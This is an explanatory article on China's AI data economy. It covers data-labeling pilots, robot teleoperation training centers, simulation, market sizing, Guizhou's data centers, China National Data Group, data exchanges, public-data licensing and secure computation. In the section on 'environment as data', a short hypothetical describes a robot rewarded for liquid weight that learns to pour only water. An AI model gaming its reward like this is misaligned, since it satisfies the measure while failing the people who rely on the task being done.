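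The government is expanding the program anyway. At the Guiyang expo, Liu Liehong announced labeling pilots in 32 more cities, with an emphasis on manufacturing, health care and transportation (China Daily, *China launches new data pilots, tests token subscriptions*, 2026). That will bring the total to 39 cities, according to *我国将在32个城市部署第二批数据标注先行先试工作* (Gao [高], 2026). In October the NDA told the existing pilots to map what datasets buyers need now and later, and to judge their work by how well it performs in applications, the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported. The agency also plans to track the use of labeled datasets that pass a quality test. Those results would be a much better measure of the program than the volume of data labeled.

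### A robot-training center in Wuhan

At the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Wuhan, 23-year-old Chen Wenhai wears a virtual-reality headset and a motion-capture suit to control a robot. The robot copies his arm and hand movements to grind coffee beans, lift a cup and pour hot water (Xinhua, *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs*, 2026). The center has more than 20 mock settings, including hospital rooms, shops and kitchens.

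While Chen works, computers record video, the robot's path, the forces on it and its touch sensor readings. At another center, in Zigong, Sichuan, the robots have pressure sensors in their fingertips and torque sensors in their joints, according to the trade publication All About Industries. These recordings have to be synchronized. An earlier Beijing list of wanted datasets specifies at least 30 readings a second from every sensor in a robot hand and arm, with clocks that differ by no more than 16 milliseconds. A hand moving at one meter a second travels 1.6 centimeters in that time, enough for the data to show a touch before the fingers reach the cup.

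During training, the model receives one moment of the recording, including the camera image and the position of each joint, and predicts the operator's next movement. The operator's recorded movement serves as the label, so nobody needs to label each frame by hand. People still have to name the task and mark failed attempts.

The internet has plenty of videos of people making coffee but very little of the data a robot needs to learn the task. A video doesn't show how hard the fingers press on the cup or when the grip begins to slip. It also shows a human hand, which a robot with three fingers or a stiffer wrist can't copy directly. Training data for language models was easier to get because people had already written billions of pages for other purposes, and the next word in each sentence served as a label that nobody had to add. People had no reason to record the joint angles and grip forces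 of humanoid robots before there were robots to train.

Collecting the data is slow. Only about three and a half hours of Chen's eight-hour day yield usable data, and even a simple motion may take hundreds or thousands of repetitions. Beijing Inspire-Robots Technology, which makes robot hands, told Digital Today that a hand needs more than 10,000 repetitions on average to learn one skill. At 30 seconds each, that would be 83 hours of recording, or about 24 working days at Chen's pace.

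The Wuhan center does not seem to have published its total output, but a similar one in Beijing has. Liu (2026) reported in *Over 100 Androids Train for Precision Tasks* that the robotics company X-Humanoid runs more than 120 devices there, which can produce 400 hours of data a day. That is about 3.3 hours per device, close to Chen's figure. In less than half a year the center delivered nearly 20,000 hours, equal to about 50 days at full capacity. Early on, half of its recordings were unusable because bright lights washed out the pictures or robots bumped into props. After three months of training staff and tracing faults, 95 percent passed.

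The Wuhan center cost 200 million yuan and covers up to 12,000 square meters, according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026). If it runs 100 robots for 250 days a year, each producing 3.5 usable hours of data a day, and lasts five years, it would produce 87,500 hours a year at a capital cost of very roughly 460 yuan an hour. Wages of 20 yuan an hour would add about 46 yuan per usable hour. The number of robots and the pay are assumptions, but the building and machines would still cost more than the trainers even if pay were several times higher.

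That explains the interest in collecting data without robots. In The Standard's advertised jobs, people wear sensors while they tighten screws, pick fruit or fold clothes in real factories, shops and homes. These recordings are cheaper and aren't tied to one machine. Data from one robot is often hard to use on another with different joints and sensors, so ten centers with ten kinds of robot have less useful data than their combined hours suggest. Jiang Weilai, who heads X-Humanoid's center, told Liu that robot-free collection could help with this in theory but that its effectiveness needed more proof.

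Zhejiang Daily reported an industry view that a general-purpose robot model needs on the order of 10 million hours of good real-world data, while the world had 500,000 hours at the start of 2026. The 10 million figure is a guess, because nobody has yet trained such a model. Thirty centers the size of X-Humanoid's, running every day, would need a little over two years to make up the shortfall. China had at least 30 collection facilities at the end of 2025, according to The Standard, though many are probably smaller than that. A state-owned data group in Guizhou aims to collect a million hours in three years.

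Public money pays for much of this. In Beijing's Shijingshan district, the local government supplied the site and funding for a training center, and a robotics company supplied the equipment and staff, according to the government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025). Hou (2026) reported in *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* that the center has nearly 200 trainers for 100 robots.

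Centers like this also buy robots. China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, and training centers and research labs were among the main users, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Zhu Kai, the general manager of the Shijingshan center, told The Standard that fewer than 5 percent of the 23,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 could do practical work on a production line. He blamed a shortage of good data, which is what his center produces. If his figure is right, robot sales currently depend heavily on buyers who don't need robots that can do factory work, such as subsidized training centers. Unitree, a robot maker that listed its shares in Shanghai in August, also told investors that too little high-quality data was holding back its models, along with weak computing power.

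### What grew by 478 percent

CGTN reported that data production in embodied AI, the official term for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, rose 477.78 percent in 2025. The figure comes from the national survey of data resources. CGTN gave no starting amount, and officials do not seem to have published one.

The statisticians probably calculated the 477.78 percent growth rate from two short, rounded figures, such as 5.2 and 0.9 or 0.52 and 0.09. Growth at that rate makes the new amount 5.7778 times the old one, and 52 divided by 9 is 5.7778. Apart from multiples such as 104 and 18, no other pair of whole numbers with a base below 1,500 gives the same percentage. The survey's growth rate for the low-altitude economy, which covers drones and similar aircraft, is exactly 75 percent, the same as a rise from 4 to 7.

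If the base was 9 after rounding, its actual value could have been anywhere from 8.5 to 9.5 and true growth anywhere from about 440 to 520 percent, so the decimals in the growth figure are meaningless. Because the unit is unknown, the figure can't show whether robot data is now plentiful. It probably isn't comparable with hours of training data either, because a survey of data production can include sensor readings that nobody keeps or trains on. The figure most likely reflects growth from a very small base, which fits the large gap between 500,000 hours and 10 million.

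### Simulators and "environment as data"

A simulator can produce robot data without a physical robot. Engineers build a virtual kitchen, and software calculates how a virtual arm and cup move when they touch. Because the software placed the cup, it has a record of the cup's exact position, outline and weight, and can label every image perfectly. It can also change the lighting or the cup's shape and run the task thousands of times overnight.

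The same method could help the metal parts factory, where real cracks are rare. Software could draw cracks onto pictures of undamaged parts and record where it put them. But if the drawn cracks were straighter or darker than real ones, the model would learn to find drawn cracks instead of real ones. Inspectors would label fewer pictures and spend more time judging whether the artificial ones were realistic. They would still have to label real pictures for the final test, since a test made with the same software would repeat its mistakes.

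When a robot touches something, small errors in simulated friction or in how a simulated cloth folds can make a movement that works in the simulator fail on a real table. Staff at a Hangzhou test site told Zhejiang Daily that robots trained mostly on simulated data did well in practice runs but could not cope with a complicated real setting, and an X-Humanoid worker made a similar point about touch and force. Both work for organizations that collect real data. Buyers seem to want a mixture. Beijing's third list of 2026 asks for simulated data in the same request as first-person video, wearable-sensor recordings and data from remotely operated robots. Simulation can supply variety cheaply, while a smaller amount of real data corrects errors in the simulated physics.

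Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has proposed relying more on data produced while a task is being carried out. He said at the Guiyang expo that AI was moving from problems with clear answers to open-ended work in science and industry. In such work, data arises "throughout the process of experimentation, feedback and correction," Yin and Liu quoted him as saying. He called this "environment as data."

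When a model designs a battery material, no expert can label the right answer in advance because nobody knows it. Instead, the model proposes a recipe, a laboratory makes the material, and an instrument measures how much charge it holds. That measurement serves as the label. Training then makes the model more likely to propose recipes like the successful ones, and the process repeats. This method suits programming especially well because a computer can run code and check the result in seconds.

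Human work shifts to designing the task and its scoring. A robot barista could earn points for the weight of liquid in the cup, which a scale can measure without a labeler. But it might then learn to pour hot water and skip the coffee. Someone has to notice this and add a test for coffee, and later perhaps another for spills. People still have to rate qualities that no instrument measures well, such as how comfortable a patient finds a robot's help.

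Physical feedback is also slow, because a person often has to clean up after a robot's failed attempt, while a program can restart a failed test instantly. Remotely operated demonstrations are therefore likely to remain useful as a starting point, since a robot that already succeeds occasionally can learn from its own attempts much faster than one that never succeeds.

### The size of the trade

IDC put China's market for "AI basic data services" at 6.262 billion yuan in 2025, up 27.8 percent, and expects it to reach 7.834 billion in 2026, according to Wang Mengyao's *报告称2025年中国AI基础数据服务市场规模逾62亿元* (王, 2026). The 2026 forecast, about $1.2 billion, is just over a thousandth of the 6.78 trillion yuan reported for the whole data industry in 2025. IDC had not previously measured this business separately, according to 每日经济新闻's *IDC：预计2026年中国人工智能基础数据服务市场规模78.34亿元* (2026). IDC expects the market to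 grow by an average of 19.6 percent a year from 2025 to 2030, which would bring it to about 15.3 billion yuan.

The press accounts don't say how IDC defines the market, but the companies it names suggest that it means selling data collection and labeling to other firms. They include the specialists Appen, Speechocean, Datatang and Jinglianwen, along with Baidu and China Telecom. Smaller suppliers that aren't named have 56.3 percent of the market. IDC found little difference between the leading companies' products, and customers choose partly on labor costs and speed. That is hard to reconcile with the official description of a high-skill industry, although IDC advises suppliers to recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers and to charge for results instead of volume.

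A market estimate of this kind normally counts what customers pay outside suppliers. If IDC follows that practice, its estimate excludes the time of DeepSeek's researchers and the work a hospital's doctors do on the hospital's own records. It would also exclude the data that X-Humanoid's center supplies to its own developers, and a local government's spending on a robot center unless the center sold its recordings.

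The employment figures suggest that IDC's forecast leaves out a large share of labeling work. Dividing the entire 2026 forecast among the 140,000 workers in the seven cities gives about 56,000 yuan each, or 4,700 a month, to cover wages, offices, software and profit. That leaves nothing for Guizhou's 16,000 workers or anyone elsewhere. Some of the 140,000 may work part-time, and cities have a reason to count generously, but many of these workers probably label data for their own employer or on projects that IDC doesn't include.

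If in-house work and public robot centers brought spending to five times IDC's 2026 forecast for customer spending on AI data services, the total would be 39 billion yuan, only 0.6 percent of the 6.78 trillion yuan data industry. Robot data alone could affect the AI data services market more than the industry as a whole. At the Wuhan estimate of roughly 500 yuan an hour, 10 million hours of robot data would cost 5 billion yuan, nearly two-thirds of IDC's forecast.

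## Guizhou and the move of computing to the west

Training a model on labeled data takes a lot of chips, and China has put many of them far from its biggest cities. Guizhou, the expo's host province, had 50 key data centers in late July 2026, with a capacity of 176.57 EFLOPS, 98.4 percent of it for AI, Xinhua reported. One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second. The province had less than 1 EFLOPS in about 2021. Forty of the 50 centers were running, according to a Guizhou Daily article on Xinhuanet, and the others were presumably still under construction.

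### Why data centers went there

Guizhou is mountainous, inland and relatively poor. It began planning clusters of data centers in 2013, according to People's Daily Online's *Computing services revenue exceeds 80 bln yuan in SW China's Guizhou* (2026), and the three state telecom companies started building the next year. The province later became the country's first national pilot zone for big data. Apple moved most of its Chinese users' data there in 2018, after a new law required foreign technology companies to store such data in China, according to Sinocities' *How is China's "Eastern Data Western Compute"(东数西算) developing?*

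Guizhou's average temperature is about 15°C, so outside air can provide much of the cooling for servers. The province has plenty of hydropower, wind and solar power, and it lies far from the main earthquake zones. It also had empty land. A shopkeeper in Gui'an New Area, the district near Guiyang where most of the data centers stand, told AFP that the place "used to be a barren mountain" (The Straits Times, *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills*, 2026).

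Huawei Cloud says computing in Guiyang costs about 30 percent less than on the coast because of power prices, climate and scale. For AI, cheap power can explain only a little of that saving. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, cites an estimate that electricity makes up 60 to 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, but those exclude the building and the chips. In *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, Irene and Nick of the newsletter ChinaTalk cite an estimate that electricity is about 5 percent of a large AI center's total cost over three years. If so, halving the power price would reduce the total cost by about 2.5 percent.

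Getting enough power may matter more for data centers than its price. Energy quotas limit growth around Shanghai, and in some parts of China a grid connection takes longer to build than the data center itself, according to *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in The Star and based on BloombergNEF research.

### Which jobs can run far away

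The central government launched the "East Data, West Computing" plan in February 2022, with eight regional hubs containing ten clusters of data centers. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia are the remote hubs. The other four are around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, and the western cities of Chengdu and Chongqing. Under the plan, the eastern hubs handle work that needs a fast response, such as requests from self-driving cars, while storage and model training move west.

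A China Mobile line from Guizhou carries data 2,800 kilometers in 14 milliseconds, Ohsem (2026) reported. That is almost exactly the speed of light in optical fiber, about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The province advertises delays of 10 milliseconds to the Guangdong area and 20 to the regions around Beijing and Shanghai, according to a promotional page in People's Daily (2026) that used figures from Guizhou's Party propaganda department.

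Suppose the metal parts factory is near Shanghai. Its conveyor belt moves at 2 meters a second, so a part takes 15 milliseconds to travel the 3 centimeters from the camera to a jet of air that blows cracked parts off the belt. If the pictures went to Guizhou, the network alone would take 20 milliseconds, and the part would already be a centimeter past the jet. The inspection model therefore has to run in or near the factory. But the factory can send its pictures to Guizhou to train the next version, because a 20-millisecond delay makes no difference to training that takes ten hours.

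Chatbots and agents are closer to training than to inspection in how much network delay they can tolerate. A 500-token answer written at 50 tokens a second takes 10 seconds, and few users would notice another fiftieth of a second. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in an Australian research institute's The Strategist, argues that running models for users requires low-delay networks, which keeps the work in the east. Driving and some games do require them, but this is a weak objection to moving the fastest-growing token services west. Film effects can also be rendered remotely, and the Gui'an supercomputing center rendered more than 40 percent of those in the animated film *Ne Zha 2*.

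The cost of moving data has been a bigger obstacle. Sending a million 2-megabyte pictures over a line that carries one gigabit a second would take about four and a half hours. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), an analysis for an Estonian defense research institute, reports that renting such a line between east and west cost about 160,000 yuan a month and made up 75 percent of the total cost of some jobs. In June 2026, the China Securities Journal reported that a line that might once have cost more than a million yuan a year now cost 200,000 to 300,000.

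### A large but shrinking share

The NDA put China's AI computing capacity at 2,400 EFLOPS in July 2026, so Guizhou has about 7 percent. The industry ministry's separate count was 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, up 177 percent in a year, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). These totals describe what the chips could do at full speed, and they depend on the precision of the calculations because a chip can do more each second at lower precision. Hanso found that regions quoted capacity at different levels of precision, so provincial shares are approximate.

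Guizhou's computing capacity nearly tripled in 2025, but its share of the national total has fallen since. At the end of that year the province had about 160 EFLOPS, according to 新华网. That was about 10 percent of the national figure for AI computing, which CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) puts at 1,590 EFLOPS. In the next seven months, Guizhou's capacity grew by about 10 percent and the country's by about 50 percent.

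Northern and northwestern China had more than half of the country's planned data center capacity, The Star reported. Inner Mongolia sells green power at about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and its network delay to Beijing is at most 5 milliseconds, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Its capital, Hohhot, already has more than 125 EFLOPS of computing power and sets aside 128 million yuan a year to support the industry, Lian (2026) reported. National energy policy also favors the north. In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, Ma (2026) argues that Beijing wants computing to absorb surplus wind and solar power. Guizhou is not among the regions he names as having the largest surplus.

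The NDA said in July that the eight hubs held over 80 percent of national AI capacity, while another official statement put their share at nearly 90 percent. A difference of ten percentage points would be 240 EFLOPS, more than Guizhou's total capacity. The hubs include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so neither figure shows that computing has moved west. Irene and Nick argue that most new capacity has gone to the outskirts of rich eastern cities, and they list Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu ahead of Guizhou in a 2025 ranking. Their criticism applies more to the project as a whole than to Guizhou. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) puts Jiangsu's capacity at 88.29 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, which is a little over half of Guizhou's total.

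### How much of it is in use

In 2023, an average of 61.9 percent of the racks in the eight hubs were in use, according to Xinhua's *China generates over 32 zettabytes of data in 2023* (2024). Officials do not seem to have published a newer average. The best later figure comes from a Beijing telecommunications association, which found in May 2025 that the Gui'an cluster and two others in the west were using only 34 to 41 percent of their racks, Hanso reported. The association also found that many western centers mostly stored data rather than processing it.

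In August 2026, by contrast, Guizhou Daily put the province's computing use rate at more than 96 percent. Demand rose sharply in the 15 months between the two reports, but they may also measure different things. The newspaper did not define its rate, and a party newspaper promoting its province's data centers has a strong incentive to choose the most flattering measure. For example, if a center has room for 1,000 racks and has installed 400, its rack-use rate is 40 percent. If customers have rented 384 of those 400, the operator can report that 96 percent of its installed capacity is in use. If the chips in the rented racks are busy half the time, the center is doing about 19 percent of the work it could do at full capacity.

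TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* repeated estimates that many Chinese data centers run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Those estimates could be consistent with both figures. Irene and Nick reported that Science and Technology Daily described one center outside a western city that had filled less than half of its racks and was using less than 30 percent of its installed servers' capacity. The center still cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

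Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and found many empty racks but too little computing capacity for AI. They attribute this to the industry's early focus on building for many small customers. A rack designed for ordinary servers often lacks the power and cooling that AI chips need, and a suitable rack is no use to an operator that can't buy chips. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told the China Securities Journal that his company had never had quite enough computing power.

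Electricity use is an independent check on how much of the computing equipment is running. Big data operations in Gui'an used 1.93 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 52.2 percent more than a year earlier, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI and Data Centers Surge in Guian as First-Half Electricity Demand Jumps* (2026). That averages about 440 megawatts, so many machines are clearly running. But the province's computing capacity probably doubled over the same period, which would mean that electricity use per unit of capacity fell. The new chips may be more efficient, or some may be idle. There is no comparable official figure for water use.

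The central government now requires large projects to get national approval before construction. Zhongwei, in Ningxia, pays its incentives only after a builder has found customers and installed their equipment. Both rules should help, though a shared national network is still a long way off. At the end of 2025 the national platform could assign work to only 110,000 PFLOPS, about 7 percent of the country's AI capacity.

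### What the province earns

Guizhou earned 82.4 billion yuan from computing services in 2025, People's Daily Online reported. That seems too high to come only from renting out machines in the province. According to China Daily (2026), Guizhou added about 95 EFLOPS that year and invested just over 22 billion yuan in computing facilities. That is about 230 million yuan per EFLOPS, while revenue was about 800 million yuan per EFLOPS of average capacity, over three times as much. If all of that revenue came from rentals, the chips would pay for themselves in a few months and data centers would not need construction subsidies. The investment figure may leave out servers that customers supplied, but the revenue probably also includes cloud software, storage, and sales that companies book in Guizhou for work done elsewhere.

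The province's share of the wider data industry is much smaller than its share of computing. 新华网 reported that its digital industries had an output of 280 billion yuan in 2025, including 120 billion from making electronics. The table counts the other 160 billion as data industry output, which is probably an overestimate.

| 2025 | Guizhou | China | Guizhou's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing, end of year | about 157 EFLOPS | 1,590 EFLOPS | 10% |
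| Data industry output | up to 160 billion yuan | 6.78 trillion yuan | up to 2.4% |
| Core AI industry | 24 billion yuan | 1.2 trillion yuan | 2% |

Guizhou is poor and has a little under 3 percent of China's people, so these industry shares aren't bad. But computing has moved west much more than the business built on it, and eastern China still produces 77 percent of the data industry's output. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Guizhou while keeping its programmers, customers and most of its profit in Shanghai.

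Data centers also employ few people once they are built. Andrew Stokols, a researcher at Singapore Management University, told AFP that they do not necessarily have a "huge spillover effect" on local jobs. Residents near the Gui'an centers were more positive, and one said all the villagers in her neighborhood now found work nearby, though AFP noted that China tightly controls dissent. The district gained 22,300 permanent residents in 2025, and its training program has placed more than 5,000 data specialists in jobs, according to China Daily. Officials do not seem to publish how many people the data centers employ or how much tax the centers pay.

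DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, points out that Guizhou's economy grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, while its wage growth was the second slowest in the country. Data centers have therefore not made the province's workers rich, but they employ too few people to have much effect on the average wage, so the comparison is not evidence that they held wages down.

Debt is a more serious concern. In 2024 Guizhou ranked 30th among China's provinces on debt relative to revenue and 27th relative to GDP, near the bottom on both. Much of the borrowing paid for infrastructure other than data centers, and it is unclear how much they added to the debt. The Strategist says Guizhou "has not turned a profit" on the data centers, but it gives no financial accounts to support this.

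The province also subsidizes its customers. It has paid out more than 138 million yuan in computing vouchers, and over 90 percent of the 270 or so recipients came from outside the province. The sum is tiny compared with 82.4 billion yuan of revenue, but it means a poor province is paying customers from richer ones to use its machines. It plans to raise the yearly voucher budget from 80 million yuan to 140 million.

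### From storage to AI services

Guizhou officials say the province is changing from a "data warehouse" into a "computing workshop." According to Yin and Liu, its Party secretary, Xu Lin, said at the expo that Guizhou had opened more than 25,000 datasets to the public, developed 150 public-data products and found more than 170 uses for AI in key sectors. The product count needs some caution because other reports differ. 新华网 reported 235 in January, while the People's Daily page gave 147 in August and said that the first 85 had gone on sale. Officials have probably been counting different things.

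An open dataset may also be far from ready for AI. A provincial platform for training data, which opened in July 2026, had just over a hundred high-quality datasets. Its specialties included astronomy, mountain tourism and the local liquor.

Some of the new uses are real businesses. In Shibing county, an AI agent identifies traditional patterns in Miao embroidery and generates dozens of new designs. Machines sew the basic shapes and people finish the details by hand, which has reportedly raised production efficiency by more than 80 percent. But this work doesn't require a data center in Guizhou, because the fast lines that let Shanghai companies use Guizhou's chips work in both directions. Having data centers nearby therefore gives a local AI company little advantage beyond subsidies and perhaps a lower price.

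Two Guizhou companies are also building a token factory with the AI infrastructure company SiliconFlow. Databao, a data company in the province, says its platform handles more than 10 billion tokens a day. That is about 0.002 percent of the national total in June. At 1 yuan per million tokens, that volume would bring in 10,000 yuan a day.

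## China National Data Group and the market for data

Developers in any Chinese city can rent chips in Guizhou, but they can't rent a power company's records in the same way. The central government opened China National Data Group on 20 October 2026 to work on that problem. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang unveiled the company's plaque in Xiong'an, a new city in Hebei province outside Beijing, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026). It is the 100th state-owned company under direct central control.

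The company register puts its capital at 30 billion yuan, as 钛媒体's *国家数据集团有限公司已完成工商登记，注册资本300亿元* (2026) reported:

| Owner | Stake | Capital promised (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| The State Council's asset regulator, SASAC | 20% | 6 |
| China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom | 15% each | 4.5 each |
| State Grid, China Southern Power Grid | 12.5% each | 3.75 each |
| China Xiong'an Group | 10% | 3 |

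The phone and power companies together hold 70 percent of the group. Its capital of 30 billion yuan is large for this market, nearly eight times the data assets that all of China's listed companies had on their books in December 2025, but the group may not have received all of it yet.

China National Data Group's chairman, Jian Qin, used to run China Unicom. Its general manager, Chen Ronghui, was a deputy head of the NDA and before that ran Fujian province's data group. Zhang Xianghong, who advises the NDA, said in Yicai Global's *China Forms Data Resource Development Firm in Xiong’an New Area* (2026) that the agency designs the rules while the company handles operations.

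The group calls itself a "national team for data services," a leader in connecting data infrastructure and a strategic force in data technology, according to *China establishes data-focused new central SOE to unlock data value* (2026). 新华网 reported that it plans to clean and organize data for whole industries and to supply datasets and text for training AI.

Sun Yi, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, called the data held by the group's owners a rare "rich ore." 新华网 reported that the phone companies have communications data on more than a billion users, and the power companies have live data on how the country generates, moves and uses electricity. But a company does not get its shareholders' data when they buy shares in it, and the group does not seem to have published a list of the data it will control. China Southern Power Grid has offered to connect its energy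 data platform to the group's, which suggests that the group will mostly arrange access to data that stays where it is.

### Why data is hard to sell

Suppose the metal parts factory applies for a loan and tells the bank that it works three shifts a day. The power company's meter readings would show whether the machines run at night. The bank would pay for that information, and the power company could send it at almost no cost.

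Data is so easy to copy that the first sale may also be the last. The bank could pass the file to other lenders, who would then have no reason to buy it. The bank also can't tell whether meter readings predict bad loans until it has tested them on old loans, but once it has a copy to test, it already has the data it would be paying for. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962.

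It is also unclear who may sell the readings. The power company collected them, but they describe the factory's business. China separates the rights to hold, use and operate data, which offers a way to divide the claims. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found in 2025 that nobody had yet turned the definitions of these rights into rules a company could apply directly. Li Jin, a researcher on state-owned companies, told Yicai that establishing rights, setting prices, trading and dividing the money had all remained difficult after past reforms.

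Managers also fear punishment. If the readings leak, investigators may blame the manager who released them, while a manager who refuses every request avoids that risk. The academy wants officials to excuse data holders who met an agreed technical standard before something went wrong, and to waive penalties for a first breach that the holder fixes in time. This would probably lead holders to share more data, but it would also leave more of the risk with the people whose data leaks.

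### The exchanges and the trade outside them

Local governments first tried to solve these problems by opening data exchanges, which were meant to bring buyers and sellers together under common rules. Guizhou opened the first in 2015. A manager there predicted 10 billion yuan of trade, but by 2019 the exchange was handling about 5 million yuan a year, according to Stokols (2026) in *China's National Data Group 国家数据集团*.

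Beijing and Shanghai opened data exchanges in 2021, and Shenzhen and Guangzhou followed in 2022. Stokols reports a 2023 turnover of 1.16 billion yuan for Shanghai's data asset market, but that market opened only in June 2024, so the figure presumably covers the whole exchange. The Beijing exchange had registered nearly 10 billion yuan of deals by January 2025, according to a Beijing Daily headline that the academy cites. Newer turnover figures for individual exchanges are hard to find, and Shenzhen's are missing even for earlier years.

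The NDA estimated that exchanges handled over 30 billion yuan of the roughly 160 billion yuan in data trade nationwide in 2024, or about 19 percent. The true share is probably lower, because the 30 billion includes deals that companies made on their own and only registered with an exchange, perhaps because a local government rewards them for registering.

Data is harder to trade on an exchange than a company's shares, which are interchangeable. A bank that wants meter readings needs particular customers, months and formats, and its own arrangements for encryption and delivery, so it has to talk to the power company anyway. An executive at a data analytics firm in Shanghai told Stokols that companies can just sign a contract with each other, and that the exchanges are more for the public sector. Private firms also worry that using an exchange could attract regulators or give away trade secrets.

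People have long traded data without an exchange. In 1803 London tailors began swapping the names of customers who did not pay their debts, and their list grew into the credit bureau Experian. In China, credit and identity checks are the most mature data products, and the academy describes them as a crowded business with thin profits. The private market also has monopolies. In December 2022 China's market regulator found that CNKI, which sells subscriptions to academic papers, had been abusing its dominant position since 2014.

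The exchanges have responded by specializing and writing more rules. The Guiyang exchange has 21 sections for fields such as farming and medicine, and Shenzhen's has issued 60 sets of rules, guidelines and technical specifications. Jiangsu province has told its exchanges to merge into one. Better rules may help with legal risk, but buyers and sellers still have to work out the details.

Firms' transactions in data products and services rose 39.8 percent in 2025, and the number of products rose 29.29 percent, according to *In 2025, the transaction volume of data products and services* (2026), an item from GMT8 Press. Officials do not seem to have published the amount in yuan. If the percentage refers to money and the base was the 160 billion yuan of 2024, the total for 2025 was about 224 billion, or 3.3 percent of the data industry's output. CITIC Securities had forecast about 200 billion,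 环球网 reported. The 224 billion estimate could be far off, since the percentage may come from a survey of companies with a different total. On either base, average transactions per product rose only about 8 percent, so most of the growth came from an increase in the number of products.

### How governments license public data

Government bodies hold data that private firms would find useful, such as land records, court judgments and hospital statistics, and have long published some of it for free. By July 2024, 243 provincial and city governments ran open-data websites with more than 370,000 datasets, according to Fudan University figures that the academy cites. Zheng Lei, who heads the Fudan laboratory behind that count, told People's Daily that much of the open data is hard to use, falls short on quality and lacks proper rules for access (新华网 carried the interview).

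Since 2025, national rules have set out another method, in which a government licenses an operator to turn public data into products. The government registers the data, publishes a plan for the license and signs an agreement with the operator. The operator, often a state-owned data group, cleans the data, removes what it must not disclose, and sells a service such as a yes-or-no check. Stokols reported that the head of Qingdao's data group compared its work to that of a company that levels land and lays pipes so that others can build.

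The operator must provide products free for public administration and public welfare, but may charge businesses up to a government-guided price, according to Huang Yuxuan and Ma Shuaiyuan of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. Officials cap the operator's total revenue and its individual charges. By August 2025 the national register listed more than 11,000 public data resources and just over 700 products.

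Public accounts of data sales rarely give the product, the price and the terms together. The best documented case comes from Fujian, where an operator delivered the country's first licensed products at government-guided prices in June 2025. The academy reported that the contracts were worth just over 1 million yuan. It did not name the buyers or the products, but it did describe the terms. Buyers in Fujian pay a technical service fee based on how much data their application uses, plus a fee for storage and computing. The operator waives the technical service fee for public welfare projects.

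At assumed prices, the bank in the earlier example might check 200,000 loan applicants a year at 4 yuan each and pay another 100,000 yuan for storage and computing. Its bill would be 900,000 yuan, close to the real contracts. A charity using the same data to find poor households would pay 100,000 yuan.

The price cap is hard to set because it depends on a forecast of demand. Suppose officials let the operator earn 20 million yuan a year and expect 5 million checks, so they set the ceiling at 4 yuan per check. If banks ask for 10 million checks, the operator's revenue would reach 40 million yuan, twice the limit, unless officials cut the price. Its costs would hardly change, since each extra check costs almost nothing. Officials therefore need to review prices often, at least while demand is growing. A ceiling that stays too high for years would keep out the small companies that licensing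 is supposed to help.

### Computing on data without taking a copy

Licensing determines who may sell data, but a buyer with a copy can still pass it on. A secure data space (a "trusted data space" in official documents) lets the buyer use the data without receiving a copy.

In the loan example, the bank and the power company would first prove their identities to the system. The bank would see a catalog describing the meter readings, but not the readings themselves. They would then agree on a digital contract allowing the bank's program to read 24 months of data on consenting applicants, for credit scoring only, until the end of the year. The bank would send its program to run where the data is stored and return one score per applicant. The system would refuse any other request and keep a log.

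This also gets around most of Arrow's paradox. Before paying, the bank could run its program on 10,000 old loans and see whether the readings would have identified more of the borrowers who defaulted. It would learn how good the data is without being able to take it away.

Other methods hide the data even from whoever runs the computers. Suppose three factories want to know their average number of cracks per 100,000 parts, but none will reveal its own number. The true numbers are 12, 20 and 31. Each factory splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others:

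| | Piece for factory A | Piece for factory B | Piece for factory C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 50 | −70 | 32 | 12 |
| B's number | −15 | 45 | −10 | 20 |
| C's number | 8 | 3 | 20 | 31 |
| Sum of pieces held | 43 | −22 | 42 | 63 |

Each factory adds up the pieces it holds and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to 63, so the average is 21. A real system draws the pieces from an enormous range, so that a single piece reveals nothing about the number it came from.

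The answer can still reveal private data. If only two factories took part, each could subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's. A bank that could ask unlimited questions about one customer could slowly rebuild that customer's records. A secure space therefore needs to limit questions as well as copying. It also cannot fix bad data. If a factory enters a false number, the others will get a wrong average even if the calculation is correct.

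China is testing secure data spaces alongside five other technical approaches, including blockchain networks and a method that turns raw data into standard intermediate components. Eighteen cities were running trials in 2025, according to the academy. If each city and industry builds its own closed data space, data will remain locked in separate systems, as it was in closed databases. Connecting these systems is the part of China National Data Group's job that private firms are least likely to do on their own.

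Privacy is the main reason for caution. Phone records show where a person sleeps and works, and electricity use shows when a home is empty. Removing names protects people only a little, because very few people share both a home and a workplace. People also can't easily avoid creating these records, since hardly anyone can live without a phone or electricity.

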